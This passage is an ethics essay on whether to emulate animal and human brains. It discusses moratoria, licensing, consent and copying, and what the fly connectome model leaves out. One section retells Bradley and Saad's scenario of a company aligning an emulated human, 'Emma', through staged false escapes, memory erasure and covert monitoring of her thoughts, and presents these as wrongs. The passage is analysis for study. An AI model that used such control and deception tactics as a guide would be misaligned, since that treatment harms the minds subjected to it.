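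Metzinger wants researchers to spend the intervening years studying suffering, and as a start he proposes four necessary conditions for it. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states with a negative value that become part of that model, and experience those states as real, with no awareness that they are representations. Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, which gives the designer of a new AI something to aim for but helps much less with emulation. The builder of an emulated mouse copies whatever the mouse's brain contains, so if living mice meet all four conditions, a faithful enough copy may too.

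Metzinger himself raises a serious difficulty for his proposal, which is that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be what first creates it. Scientists could still study living animals and human volunteers during the ban, and might learn a lot. But if only experiments on software can show whether software feels, a ban on those experiments would prevent anyone from learning enough to justify lifting it.

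*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as currently formulated and accuses Metzinger of a category error. A simpler objection is that parents also risk adding to the world's suffering when they have children, so much depends on what counts as a very good reason. Sparing laboratory animals might be one. If emulated mice felt nothing and replaced living ones, banning the emulations would increase suffering, and someone who calls the risk incalculable can't easily show that the ban is safer. Metzinger could reply that wrongly allowing emulations could be worse than wrongly banning them, because the harm to laboratory animals is limited and the harm to a population of suffering machines might not be. That reply is reasonable, but it requires comparing risks that he says nobody can calculate.

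### Emma

Bradley and Saad make their case with a story set in 2080. A company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and now wants an emulated human, Emma, to do useful work. A capable mind with the wrong aims could be dangerous, so the company has to make her goals match human values, a task AI researchers call alignment.

Emma begins as a rough average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and at first her thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing and adjustment, she thinks like someone who is dreaming or psychotic. About a million years later she can think clearly, and OpenMind starts testing her. Its engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, then erase her memory and adjust her brain if she does anything undesirable. They make her anxious or afraid whenever she has certain thoughts, until she stops having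 them. For office work, they reset her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Before the full release, copies of Emma go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment. The last column of the table extends their list to an emulated mouse, assuming it can feel.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | An emulated mouse |
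|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing that the process will harm her | Applies, as it does to mice bred for experiments |
| Destruction | Deletes whole copies of her | Disputed, like the painless killing of a living mouse |
| Suffering | Uses pain, fear and bereavement to train and test her | Applies |
| Deception | Stages false escapes | Hardly applies |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its aims | Applies at most to edited fears and desires |
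| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without her knowledge | Does not apply |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour without fair pay or free consent | Hardly applies |
| Confinement | Locks her in secure virtual environments | Applies if the mouse lacks space or stimulation |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her | Applies if engineers disable something the mouse needs |
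| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or legal standing | Does not apply |

OpenMind would have to avoid or justify all ten wrongs. It would also face what Bradley and Saad call a meta-challenge: showing that no other serious wrong remains, including harms that human beings can't undergo or imagine. Nobody could meet that challenge if it's taken strictly, because nobody can rule out a harm they can't imagine. The ten specific wrongs are a much better basis for their conclusion that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like Emma's. They say developers should delay "unless and until such ethical issues are resolved". They don't claim that resolving the issues is impossible, and they don't suggest building such minds without aligning them.

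The argument relies on ordinary moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to imprison innocent people or to lie to someone on a huge scale for your own benefit, so it doesn't need a new moral theory. Bradley and Saad point out that people can accept these judgments without holding the Kantian view that lying is always wrong or believing that humans should stop having children. Someone who thinks existing ethics is sufficient can therefore still say that the laboratory should stop. The case for delay is stronger the more clearly what happens to Emma is wrong by existing ethical standards.

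The argument also doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, they argue, the risk is far higher than the public would accept from an airline or a drinks company. Over 10 billion subjective years, a 1 per cent chance means an expected 100 million years of treatment that would be grossly wrong if done to a person.

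OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good overall, especially if she gets plenty of pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose later. Giving pleasure to a later Emma also can't compensate an earlier Emma whom the engineers have deleted, just as a thief can't make amends to his victim by giving a stranger a present.

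The story exaggerates the problem in one respect. Emma isn't a copy of any particular person, and she is confused for millions of years largely because she started as an average of thousands of brains. A good scan of a single healthy brain might need much less repair, although early attempts would probably still have serious faults.

The argument is also much weaker for the animals that laboratories plan to emulate. An emulated mouse poses no risk of taking over the world, so nobody has a safety reason to deceive it or rewrite its goals. The wrongs that clearly remain are the suffering and the decision to create an animal for a harmful experiment, and existing rules for animal research already deal with both. Bradley and Saad do give one worrying example from current research. In a 2024 paper, Jung and colleagues simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in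 passing that virtual interventions have no limitations.

Bradley and Saad's proposed moratorium is nevertheless broad enough to cover the mouse emulation. It would stop the development of AI and emulation systems "more advanced than current frontier models" until somebody has an adequate plan. The most advanced whole-brain emulations so far are of flies, so the moratorium, read literally, would permit more fly emulations but stop the mouse emulation. Bradley and Saad concede that a global ban may be unrealistic and suggest milder policies. Governments could prohibit particular designs, fund research on AI safety and consciousness, or give some systems legal protection. They could also tax a system according to how many signs of moral status it shows, multiplied by how badly its users treat it.

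### Answers before the technology matures

Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* calls for much less. It covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight, and says the basic questions "must be answered before, not after, the technology matures". It also calls for oversight mechanisms to be in place before they are needed.

Requiring answers to the ethical questions before the technology matures would allow years of experiments before then. The first emulated mice would be very immature technology, so a laboratory could run thousands of defective ones before the answers were due. Requiring answers before the first run would be much stricter.

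Carboncopies has a reason not to ask for experiments to wait, since its mission includes conducting the research. Its *Transparency and Trust* describes its vision as "an expedited future" in which whole brain emulation benefits humanity. Its *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* invites the public to submit ethical concerns through a form and promises that its ethics team will review each one. This could reveal problems early, but it gives nobody the power to stop an experiment. The framework is open to revision and comment, so Carboncopies could still add a rule about which questions need answers before which experiments.

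### Subjects who cannot consent

Medical researchers normally need a volunteer's informed consent, but nobody can ask an emulation for permission before it exists. OpenMind could ask Emma later, but it would need her consent to the process that made her willing to give it, which Bradley and Saad call a "start-up problem". Her consent would also have to be informed, but many of the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

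However, nobody consents to being born. If the lack of consent were enough to make creating someone wrong, it would be wrong to have children. Parents owe their children a decent start in life, and Bostrom's principles similarly require creators to provide fairly for new beings, but not to get their agreement first.

Consent is also easier to get for a copy of one particular person than for Emma. The volunteer can agree to the study before the scan, and the emulation will remember agreeing. The emulation might still change its mind. The laboratory would then have to let it withdraw, and researchers would need to decide what withdrawal means for someone with no body to return to. This problem is a good reason to postpone emulating people, but it adds little to the case against emulating mice, because living mice can't consent either.

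### Harm multiplied by copying

An emulation would cost a great deal to develop and very little to run, so Bradley and Saad expect that companies could mass-produce copies soon after the first success. If the original had an unnoticed defect that caused constant distress, every copy would have it too. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, connects Metzinger's moratorium with the fear that mass production might cause suffering beyond human comprehension. The total suffering would depend partly on whether identical copies count separately, but it would be reckless to assume that they don't.

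Copying would multiply benefits too. A programmer who built a virtual painkiller into the original would protect every copy. More importantly, a worry about scale seems to support limiting scale. A regulator could license a few short runs of an emulated mouse while prohibiting mass production.

Such a limit is difficult to maintain once the file exists. As Sandberg warned, people can copy an emulation without leaving a trace, and nobody can recall a stolen file. A laboratory that wants to run a mouse emulation under a strict limit should therefore first have to show that it can keep the file secure. That would be a reason to wait for a particular safeguard, which good engineers might be able to provide fairly quickly.

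### Commercial pressure

Restraint may be easier before anyone depends on the technology. Bradley and Saad argue that people can judge the interests of emulations more fairly now, because useful emulations are not imminent and nobody gains much by dismissing those interests. A company that sold emulated labour would have a reason to hide signs of suffering, whether or not it reduced the suffering. Metzinger adds that suffering could become profitable if it made AI systems learn faster.

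He also experienced commercial pressure first-hand while serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. The group removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly, he says, because industry lobbyists thought a detailed discussion of such risks would damage their marketing. He concludes that scientists must first find a solution by themselves, since political institutions can't be trusted to handle the problem. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for a global ban, which only governments could enforce.

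American law's gap in protection for laboratory mice fits the worry about commercial interests, but lawmakers sometimes tighten the rules later, as Britain and the EU did for octopuses. It is already too late to act before companies get involved, since Eon plans to emulate a mouse.

A company in Eon's position could argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would get there first. Bradley and Saad consider the same excuse from OpenMind and reply that it is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it helps create the race it fears. They think the leading company has a special duty to avoid this. Their reply is a good answer to a company with enough of a lead that slowing down would slow the race, but it is less useful against many small developers, none of whom can affect the pace much by stopping. A voluntary halt would also mostly stop the conscientious ones. Geneticists have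 agreed to halts since the 1970s, so there is some evidence about whether scientists keep to them.

### What delay would cost

Waiting can also harm people and animals that already exist. Koene, writing for Carboncopies, describes how detailed recordings of a brain's structure and activity might let engineers build neuroprostheses, devices that take over brain functions, and eventually tailor them to individual patients. If a moratorium delays a patient's treatment by ten years, that patient has a serious complaint, and nobody doubts that the patient can suffer.

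Bradley and Saad consider the argument that delaying the benefits would be worse for civilisation than mistreating Emma. They reply that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of benefiting their own group, so such claims deserve suspicion. The suspicion is justified, but it doesn't follow that every such claim is false. The claim is also more persuasive when the people waiting are seriously ill than when they are customers who want cheap office work.

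How much patients would lose depends on what a moratorium covers. If it covered only running whole-brain emulations, researchers could still map brains, record from living neurons and build a prosthesis for one damaged region. A moratorium on everything that might eventually lead to an emulation would stop a large part of ordinary neuroscience. Metzinger's word "indirectly" leaves it unclear which he wants.

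Delay might also harm laboratory animals, because experiments on living mice would continue until a good emulation could replace them. Until then, though, building emulations uses extra animals, so a halt that covered this work would probably spare animals in its first few years. That would change if emulations were about to predict reliably how living mice respond to drugs. Waiting longer would then prolong painful experiments on mice, which almost certainly feel pain, to protect emulations that might not feel any.

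## The case for doing the ethics alongside the research

A rule that experiments must wait until people agree on the ethics becomes a permanent ban if they never agree. Sandberg told Live Science that there will probably never be agreement on whether software can suffer, and that there is "no easy way to prove it". He uses the point to support playing safe with emulated animals, but it is also an argument against waiting. People who would welcome a permanent ban would have to show that nobody should emulate a mouse even after decades of further thought, which is much harder than showing that nobody should do it yet.

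Whether a halt could ever end depends on how much agreement the rule demands. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, notes that some people still doubt that fish feel pain, and he suspects that reasonable people will always disagree widely about theories of consciousness. Unanimity is therefore unattainable. But British and European lawmakers protected octopuses without it, once the evidence seemed good enough. A halt that required only a similar level of agreement about emulated mice might eventually end.

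The argument also misses the proposals from Metzinger and from Bradley and Saad, neither of which makes general agreement a condition.

Governments allow and regulate experiments on living mice even though people still disagree about whether those experiments are acceptable. Anyone who would require consensus before experiments on brain emulations needs to explain why experiments on mice don't require it. An opponent of animal experiments could answer that those should have waited too, which is consistent but again amounts to a permanent ban.

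### What experiments could teach

Sandberg also thinks that people can't settle by reasoning alone whether software suffers. He suggests that they may need to ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious and is in pain. "We have to build these systems," he says. This argument does little to justify emulating mice, which can't answer. Even a human emulation's answer would be hard to interpret, because a faithful copy of someone who says she is conscious will say so too, whether or not the copy is conscious.

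A better example of research supplying useful facts is OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011 to emulate the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped the worm's wiring in the 1980s. Birch describes how, in 2014, the project connected an early version of the emulation to a Lego robot, with sonar in place of touch and electric motors in place of muscles. Stimulating the robot's nose made it stop, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward, although nobody had programmed either response. Birch expected a full emulation of the worm's behaviour to follow soon, but it hasn't.

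Money was short, but the wiring map also leaves out a lot. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or how experience changes this. The worm also steers towards a smell using a calculation inside a single neuron, where one part of the cell's long fibre tracks head position and another tracks the strength of the smell. A model that treats each neuron as a single point can't reproduce that. So an emulation can behave a little like an animal while lacking much of what goes on in the animal's nervous system, which matters when deciding how to treat it. Attempts to emulate the worm revealed this gap, but biologists could still study the missing details in living worms during a moratorium on emulation.

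*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) expects research on AI consciousness to help prevent suffering. If scientists identified a condition that consciousness requires, engineers could build useful systems that don't meet it. Scientists might also develop better tests for consciousness, or learn what causes pleasure and pain in a particular kind of system. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* adds that the hope of understanding natural consciousness has always been one of the field's main motives.

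Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's moratorium partly because engineers might create conscious AI by accident even if nobody studied AI consciousness. Their example is the Perceiver, an AI design whose makers unintentionally reproduced parts of a "global workspace", the arrangement that makes information conscious according to one leading theory. This argument is much weaker for emulation, because mapping and running 70 million neurons takes deliberate effort.

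Many of the facts a review committee would want are about engineering, such as whether a virtual painkiller silences the right pathways, whether an emulated mouse can find its way through a maze without a pain system, and how often early versions have seizures. Researchers could learn a good deal about these questions from flies, isolated circuits and runs of a few milliseconds. The need for facts is a good reason to allow those experiments, but not to run an emulation of a whole mouse for hours.

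### Regulation that runs ahead

Birch's proposals require people to agree on much less than whether a system is sentient. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Two scientists who disagree about whether flies feel anything can still agree that flies are candidates.

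Birch counts adult insects, zebrafish and mice as sentience candidates. The worm is only an "investigation priority", meaning that further research could plausibly make it a candidate. He would treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation as a candidate if it reproduced the behaviour that made people take the original animal's sentience seriously. A good mouse emulation would qualify, but Eon's fly almost certainly doesn't, since it can't learn and performs only a few actions.

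Birch argues that the rules for developing sentient AI, in which he includes brain emulations, should always be stricter than current technology requires and should account for where the technology could credibly go next. He calls this the run-ahead principle. He worries that the first candidate for sentient AI might arrive as suddenly as the atomic bomb did for people outside the Manhattan Project. Eon already plans to emulate a mouse, so governments that followed this principle would write rules for emulated mice now.

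The principle doesn't specify how strict the rules should be. Birch suggests that any company trying to create a sentience candidate, or running even a small risk of doing so, should need a licence. To get one, it would have to accept a code of practice and, if no code existed, help pay for one. He tentatively lists what the code might require:

- a written case for the work that compares its benefits, such as replacing animal experiments, with its risks
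- a review of that case by an independent panel
- immediate publication of any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal
- openness about what the company is doing, and how many candidates of each kind it is creating

Companies may object that this would expose their secrets. Birch replies that British panels already review confidential animal research, and that panel members have a strict duty not to repeat what they learn. The requirement to report numbers again raises the problem of how to count copies. A sensible code would require both the number of different brains and the number of runs, since either figure alone could mislead.

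Birch's biggest difficulty is deciding who needs a licence. A rule covering only the clearest routes to sentience would miss the language models that people argue about, but extending it to them would take in almost the whole AI industry. This is much less of a problem for brain emulation, because a rule about neuron-by-neuron emulations of candidate animals would describe the field quite exactly. Regulators would still have to decide how complete an emulation must be to require a licence.

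He thinks Metzinger's moratorium deserves serious debate. He sees little commercial value in emulating animals' nervous systems, so banning that alone would cost much less than banning language models. But he leans towards writing the codes "as we go along", because emulations could teach people about living brains and eventually replace some animal experiments. He wants citizens' assemblies to decide, by asking whether each proposed measure is acceptable in principle, reduces the risk enough, avoids unnecessary harm and is consistent with how society treats similar risks. A ban would fail these tests if a licence reduced the risk nearly as well, which depends largely on whether anyone would enforce the licence.

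### Principles for laboratories

Butlin and Lappas want organisations to make public commitments without waiting for a law. An organisation that followed their five principles would direct its research towards preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI and understanding the risks and benefits of such AI. It would build potentially conscious systems only if they contributed significantly to those aims and had effective protection from suffering, and it would proceed in phases, with advice from outside experts. It would share what it learned, except for details that could help irresponsible people build such systems, and avoid overconfident claims in public.

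Although Butlin and Lappas oppose a moratorium on research, they come close to recommending one on commercial use. Suppose a company wants to sell drug tests on emulated mice that it thinks are probably conscious. Under their principles, the project shouldn't go ahead in the current phase of AI development unless it also teaches people a good deal about protecting conscious systems. They accept mixed motives but ask for extra care. As a rough guide, they think protecting future conscious systems can justify building some experimental ones, but large-scale deployment is very unlikely to be justified.

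Some advice written for AI developers is hard to apply to emulation. One recommendation is to introduce abilities gradually and only when a system needs them, but an emulation made from a scan of a mouse's brain would have them all from the start. To add abilities gradually, an emulation laboratory would have to start with single circuits or simpler animals.

The obvious weakness is that the commitments are voluntary. Butlin and Lappas suggest that investors and other funders could require them, which would work best with laboratories that need a lot of money, as anyone trying to emulate a mouse currently does.

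### The ethics programme inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, an EU-funded project that ran from 2013 to 2023 with more than 100 partner institutions, put ethicists and scientists in the same organisation. It had an ethics and society group from the start because, according to *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, its work touched on sensitive topics ranging from animal experiments to conscious machines.

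In *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design* (2021), Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues review more than eight years of this work, in which they took part. The group set up a laboratory to think about future uses of the research, and each scientific division had a rapporteur to report ethical concerns. The group also consulted more than 3,300 citizens and published opinions on privacy, artificial intelligence and the possible misuse of civilian research.

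The programme's clearest effects were on procedures. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, credits it with developing standard operating procedures and giving people formal and informal ways to raise concerns. The group had more success when a law supported its work. Stahl and colleagues report that when the EU's data protection regulation came into force, researchers paid close attention and resources became available for a data protection officer.

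Artificial consciousness got less attention. Stahl and colleagues describe it as highly speculative and admit that legal compliance tends to dominate the agenda. They also found it hard to trace what happened to particular recommendations from the public. Since they were assessing their own work, these admissions are probably more reliable than their claims of success.

The project doesn't show whether an ethics team could stop an emulation. It first emphasised simulating the brain from the bottom up, but *Beyond Research Ethics* describes a shift to building computing infrastructure for neuroscientists. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* links high-profile criticism and public debate to the reform of the project's leadership and the clarification of its scientific aims. So public criticism seems to have changed the project's direction more than the ethics programme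 did.

### Competing protectors

Chomanski thinks the ethics of creating emulations is mostly about designing institutions, and much less about the conscience of individual researchers. His argument starts from the idea that one being is extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to refuse. An emulation is vulnerable in this way to whoever controls its computer.

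Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but the child will have an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks accepting is fine if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, and clearly wrong if everyone is cruel. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so the moral difference comes from how people are likely to use their power. In the real world, that depends heavily on the rules and incentives they face.

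But Chomanski doubts that regulators are reliably better than scientists. Companies with money at stake could gain influence over a licensing body. Child protection services are one of the nearest existing models, and he cites several studies that found no effect of their investigations on children's wellbeing. He would rather give emulations a choice. Those who could earn money might pay private agencies to protect them, and switch if the service was poor. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes.

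Competition between agencies might improve an emulated person's protection once that person has secure rights, but it can't create those rights. An emulated person can change agencies only if the owner of the computer lets the file be moved, so they first need a legal right to leave. The owner could also edit an emulation that is dissatisfied with its agency to make it satisfied.

Chomanski concedes that competing agencies probably wouldn't help emulated animals, because they can't sign contracts. His alternative is lawsuits on the animals' behalf, which might work better if laboratories had to insure against such claims. He mentions insurance mainly as a way to limit abusive suits, but an insurer would also have a reason to inspect a laboratory before covering it. He worries that countries might narrow their definition of abuse to attract laboratories, and isn't sure how to prevent that.

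### What developers and observers do now

Eon has at least acknowledged the issue. Andregg wrote in a thread on X that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that "we take the possibility seriously" (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, 2026). Butlin and Lappas recommend acknowledging uncertainty in this way. But in the same thread Andregg called the fly "a real uploaded animal", the kind of claim they warn against.

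Saying that it takes a possibility seriously doesn't commit Eon to anything in particular. That hardly matters yet, because the model is so limited and the worst thing that happens to it in the published demonstration is virtual dust on its antennae, but it would matter a great deal for an emulated mouse. Eon could make a commitment by publishing in advance what it would treat as a sign of distress and naming someone outside the company who could order it to stop.

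Eon's advisers include Sandberg, according to Mindplex, and Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. Hayworth says Eon ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim without very good evidence that it had uploaded a fly. That dispute was about science rather than welfare, but it shows how little an adviser can do when the company disagrees.

Webb, who blogs about technology, had a "nagging feeling of wrongness" about the hobbyists' flies. He thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but he is concerned that it derives from a living animal and that people who show no respect for it may show none for the connectome of a cat or a baby. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from something like it.

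Webb doesn't want people to stop playing with emulated flies. People have bred, anaesthetised and used millions of living fruit flies, for both serious and frivolous purposes, and he thinks it would be absurd to object only when the fly is a file. He wants people to begin practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways. He compares this to how he eats meat but tries not to take it for granted.

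Saying grace does not help the animal being eaten, and a grateful technician could hurt an emulated mouse as badly as an ungrateful one. Webb's suggestion makes more sense as a way to form habits while mistakes do little harm. Someone used to asking whether a fly deserves any consideration might be quicker to ask the same about a mouse. That is plausible, but it is a guess about human psychology, and centuries of saying grace haven't led people to eat less meat.

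### After the download

Nobody can withdraw the fly connectome, because thousands of people may already have copies. Licences for companies and conditions on grants don't restrain someone who has the file and can work on a laptop without a sponsor. This is tolerable for flies, since most of the demonstrations barely use the copied brain. The important decision is whether to release a mouse connectome.

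The size of a mouse brain would not reliably keep amateurs out. Scaling the male fly's 1.1-gigabyte map up to the number of neurons in a mouse gives about 460 gigabytes. Mouse neurons have more connections than a fly's, but even a file several times larger would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. At the same rate per neuron as Shiu and colleagues' fly model, simulating one second of activity in a crude mouse brain model would take about two days on one processor thread. An amateur could therefore run such a model slowly, and a company with many processors could run it much faster.

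Rules about what to publish could still do some good. Butlin and Lappas think a research team that believes it has built a conscious system should generally keep the full technical details from the public and share sensitive information only with vetted experts and authorities. A laboratory that emulated a mouse brain could publish the wiring map, which neuroscientists need, but withhold the working emulation, including its adjusted weights and saved states, so that others would have to repeat the hardest part themselves.

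Open data and code let outsiders check claims, as Mineault did with the September demonstrations. Secrecy would make such checks harder and make it easier for a company to hide signs of distress. Birch's independent panels are a reasonable compromise, since they would see what the public couldn't.

The owners of a mouse map could also attach conditions to its licence. Webb notes the irony that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome, and that people who want to connect the fly to *Super Mario 64* must supply their own copy of the game. Licences don't stop piracy, but they influence what respectable developers distribute. Legislators could go further and ban tormenting certain emulations at home, as they already do with pets. Few people who kept quiet about it would be caught, but hobbyists have so far been eager to post their results.

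### When waiting pays

Suppose a laboratory can start an experiment now or spend a year thinking about it first. Let $p$ be the chance that reflection changes the decision. Let $H$ be the expected harm this avoids, minus any benefit given up, and let $B$ be the benefit lost through the delay. If reflection changes nothing, the laboratory loses $B$. If reflection changes the decision, the laboratory still loses $B$ but avoids $H$. Compared with going ahead without reflection, the expected gain from waiting is

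$$p(H - B) + (1 - p)(-B) = pH - B$$

So waiting is better when $pH > B$. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the comparison might turn out for a fly and a mouse.

| | Fly emulation | Mouse emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is sentient | 1% | 10% |
| Suffering avoided if it is | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm avoided ($H$) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance that reflection changes the decision ($p$) | 10% | 20% |
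| Benefit lost by delay ($B$) | 20 | 500 |
| Gain from waiting ($pH - B$) | −19 | 1,500 |

On these figures, the laboratory should run the fly emulation now and wait before running the mouse emulation. With everything else fixed, waiting would be the worse choice for the mouse only if its chance of being sentient fell below 2.5 per cent. Someone who gives the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does would wait at even lower odds.

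Sandberg's doubt about agreement is in effect a reason to think $p$ is small. But a year of thought could change the decision without settling whether software feels anything. For example, the laboratory might add a virtual painkiller, shorten the runs or improve its security. The easy improvements would probably come early, so $p$ would fall with each further year. A delay that was worthwhile at first might therefore not be worth extending.

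The laboratory can also start now and do the ethics at the same time. Let $q$ be the chance that reflection during the research changes the decision, and $f$ the share of the harm that happens before it does. The expected gain, again compared with going ahead without reflection, is

$$q(1 - f)H$$

If the laboratory starts with short runs, so that $f$ is 20 per cent, and $q$ stays at 20 per cent, the gain for the mouse is 1,600 units, slightly more than the 1,500 from waiting. If the experiments supply useful facts and raise $q$ to 30 per cent, the gain is 2,400. But if the laboratory starts with mass production, so that 80 per cent of the harm comes first, and $q$ is still 20 per cent, the gain falls to 400.

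For the fly, reflecting alongside the research gains 0.8 units if $q$ is 10 per cent and $f$ is 20 per cent. A gain that small would justify a few minutes of thought but not convening a committee.

### Approving what is already under way

With short first runs, the choice for the mouse depends mainly on $q$. If $q$ is below about 19 per cent, waiting is better. Critics of ethics done alongside research expect $q$ to be low, because by the time an emulation exists, a company has hired staff, raised money and promised results. The ethicists may depend on the company for salaries or access. They can easily improve a consent form or a data policy, but it is much harder for them to tell everyone to stop.

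There is some evidence for this. The Human Brain Project's ethicists found that compliance work left little room for speculative issues, and Eon ignored Hayworth's advice. Birch also reports Metzinger's frustration that his European expert group treated long-term risks as "mere science fiction". None of these cases involved an ethicist trying to stop a harmful emulation, so they show that the tendency exists but not how often it would prevail.

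Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, connects the problem to a dilemma that David Collingridge described around 1980. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know enough to choose well. By the time they know enough, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. Rost concludes that governments should prepare for artificial sentience before anyone proves that it exists. The index rates the readiness of 31 countries and other jurisdictions. None scores above "Partially Prepared", and the United Kingdom comes first with 49 out of 100. Every jurisdiction scores best on research and worst on preparing professionals, which fits the worry that science is moving faster than oversight. But the scores are preliminary, and Rost produced them with the help of a language model.

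Defenders of doing the ethics alongside the research can answer that a moratorium only postpones the pressure from companies. Somebody has to decide when the moratorium ends, and companies that have waited for years will want permission to start. Even so, a company that hasn't built anything yet has less to lose from a refusal than one that has, so waiting still has some advantage.

Their better answer is to give the reviewers more power and independence. The data protection officer in the Human Brain Project shows that scientists find time for ethics when the law requires it. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee outside the laboratories to examine how government policy affects sentient animals, and Rost thinks such a framework could in principle extend beyond living things. The committee doesn't license experiments, so emulation would need a body with stronger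 powers.

A licence could expire after each phase unless an independent panel renewed it, so the work would stop if nobody made a decision. The company could agree to the conditions for stopping before the first run, while it still had little to lose. The panel could also publish how often it refused or changed proposals. It would need to include the changes it required because a panel that never refused anything might be weak, or laboratories might have learned not to send it bad proposals.

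## Whether anyone can tell if an emulation feels anything

A panel reviewing a mouse emulation would want to know whether it can suffer. Nobody can measure that directly, but the panel could split the question into parts that need different evidence. If one ignores the possibility that a copy has feelings the original never had, the chance that an emulation is sentient is

$$P = A \times F \times S$$

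Here $A$ is the chance that the living animal is sentient. $F$ is the chance that, if the animal is sentient, the emulation reproduces all the brain activity its sentience depends on. $S$ is the chance that reproducing this activity in software is enough to produce feelings. Biologists can study $A$ in living animals, and neuroscientists can study $F$ by comparing an emulation with a real brain. $S$ depends on the old dispute about whether a mind needs living tissue, which experiments can do much less to settle.

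### What the accuracy figures measure

Most of the evidence about $F$ comes from Shiu and colleagues, who tested 164 predictions on living flies and found that 91 per cent held. The predictions were mostly simple claims about one type of neuron, such as that it responds to water, that switching it on extends the proboscis, or that silencing it weakens the response.

The most impressive predictions were about things biologists didn't already know. They had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. When the researchers used light to switch the neurons on, flies responded less to a weak sugar solution but still drank a strong one.

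Another test involved two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, which make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same grooming neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this, although synapse counts alone would probably suggest that both groups would activate it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, although Shiu and colleagues had not confirmed this explanation in real flies.

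Some reports give the model's accuracy as 95 per cent, including the account of Eon's demonstration in Human Progress, which says that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure may come from the screen of 106 cell types, in which the model was right about 101. As with the 91 per cent, the many cell types that had no effect inflate the score. The model found only 10 of the 14 cell types that made living flies extend the proboscis.

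Neither percentage measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. The predictions also provide little evidence about feeling, because they mostly test short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel any pain, so a pathway like that can work without producing an experience.

### What the model leaves out

| Missing from the model | What it does in a living fly |
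|---|---|
| Learning | Changes the fly's responses after good and bad experiences |
| Slow chemical signals | Alter how whole groups of neurons respond, sometimes for a long time |
| Internal states | Make the fly react differently when it is hungry, aroused or ready to lay eggs |
| Background activity | Gives inhibitory neurons something to suppress |
| Differences between neurons | Let cells with different shapes and receptors process signals in different ways |
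| A real body | Sends the brain constant signals from muscles, gut and other organs |

Shiu and colleagues traced one of the model's errors to a kind of chemical signal that a map of synapses can't show. The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea communicates through neuropeptides, small molecules that carry slower signals than ordinary synapses do. When they blocked, only in those cells, a gene needed to process neuropeptides, living flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

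These omissions matter more for sentience than for reflexes. In mammals, fear, mood and lasting pain depend heavily on learning and slow chemistry. The fly model's published constants imply that the effect of one input on a neuron's voltage falls to about 1 per cent of its peak within a tenth of a second. Loops of neurons could keep some activity going for longer, but nothing in the model changes permanently, so it can't simulate learned wariness of a place where something bad happened, or lasting sensitivity after an injury.

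A simple model can also produce the right output with the wrong activity inside. According to *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system*, earlier models of the fly's sense of smell used simplified neurons and did not reproduce the rhythmic firing that odours cause in some real cells. But models with simple neurons sometimes get the activity right. Shiu and colleagues mention a similar model that reproduced the activity of the fly's internal compass, and The Transmitter reports that a simulated optic lobe accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different sights.

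The gaps would probably be more serious in a mouse. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. An emulator who had to guess the connection strengths that a connectome doesn't show might produce a generic mouse brain without the fears this particular mouse had learned.

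### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

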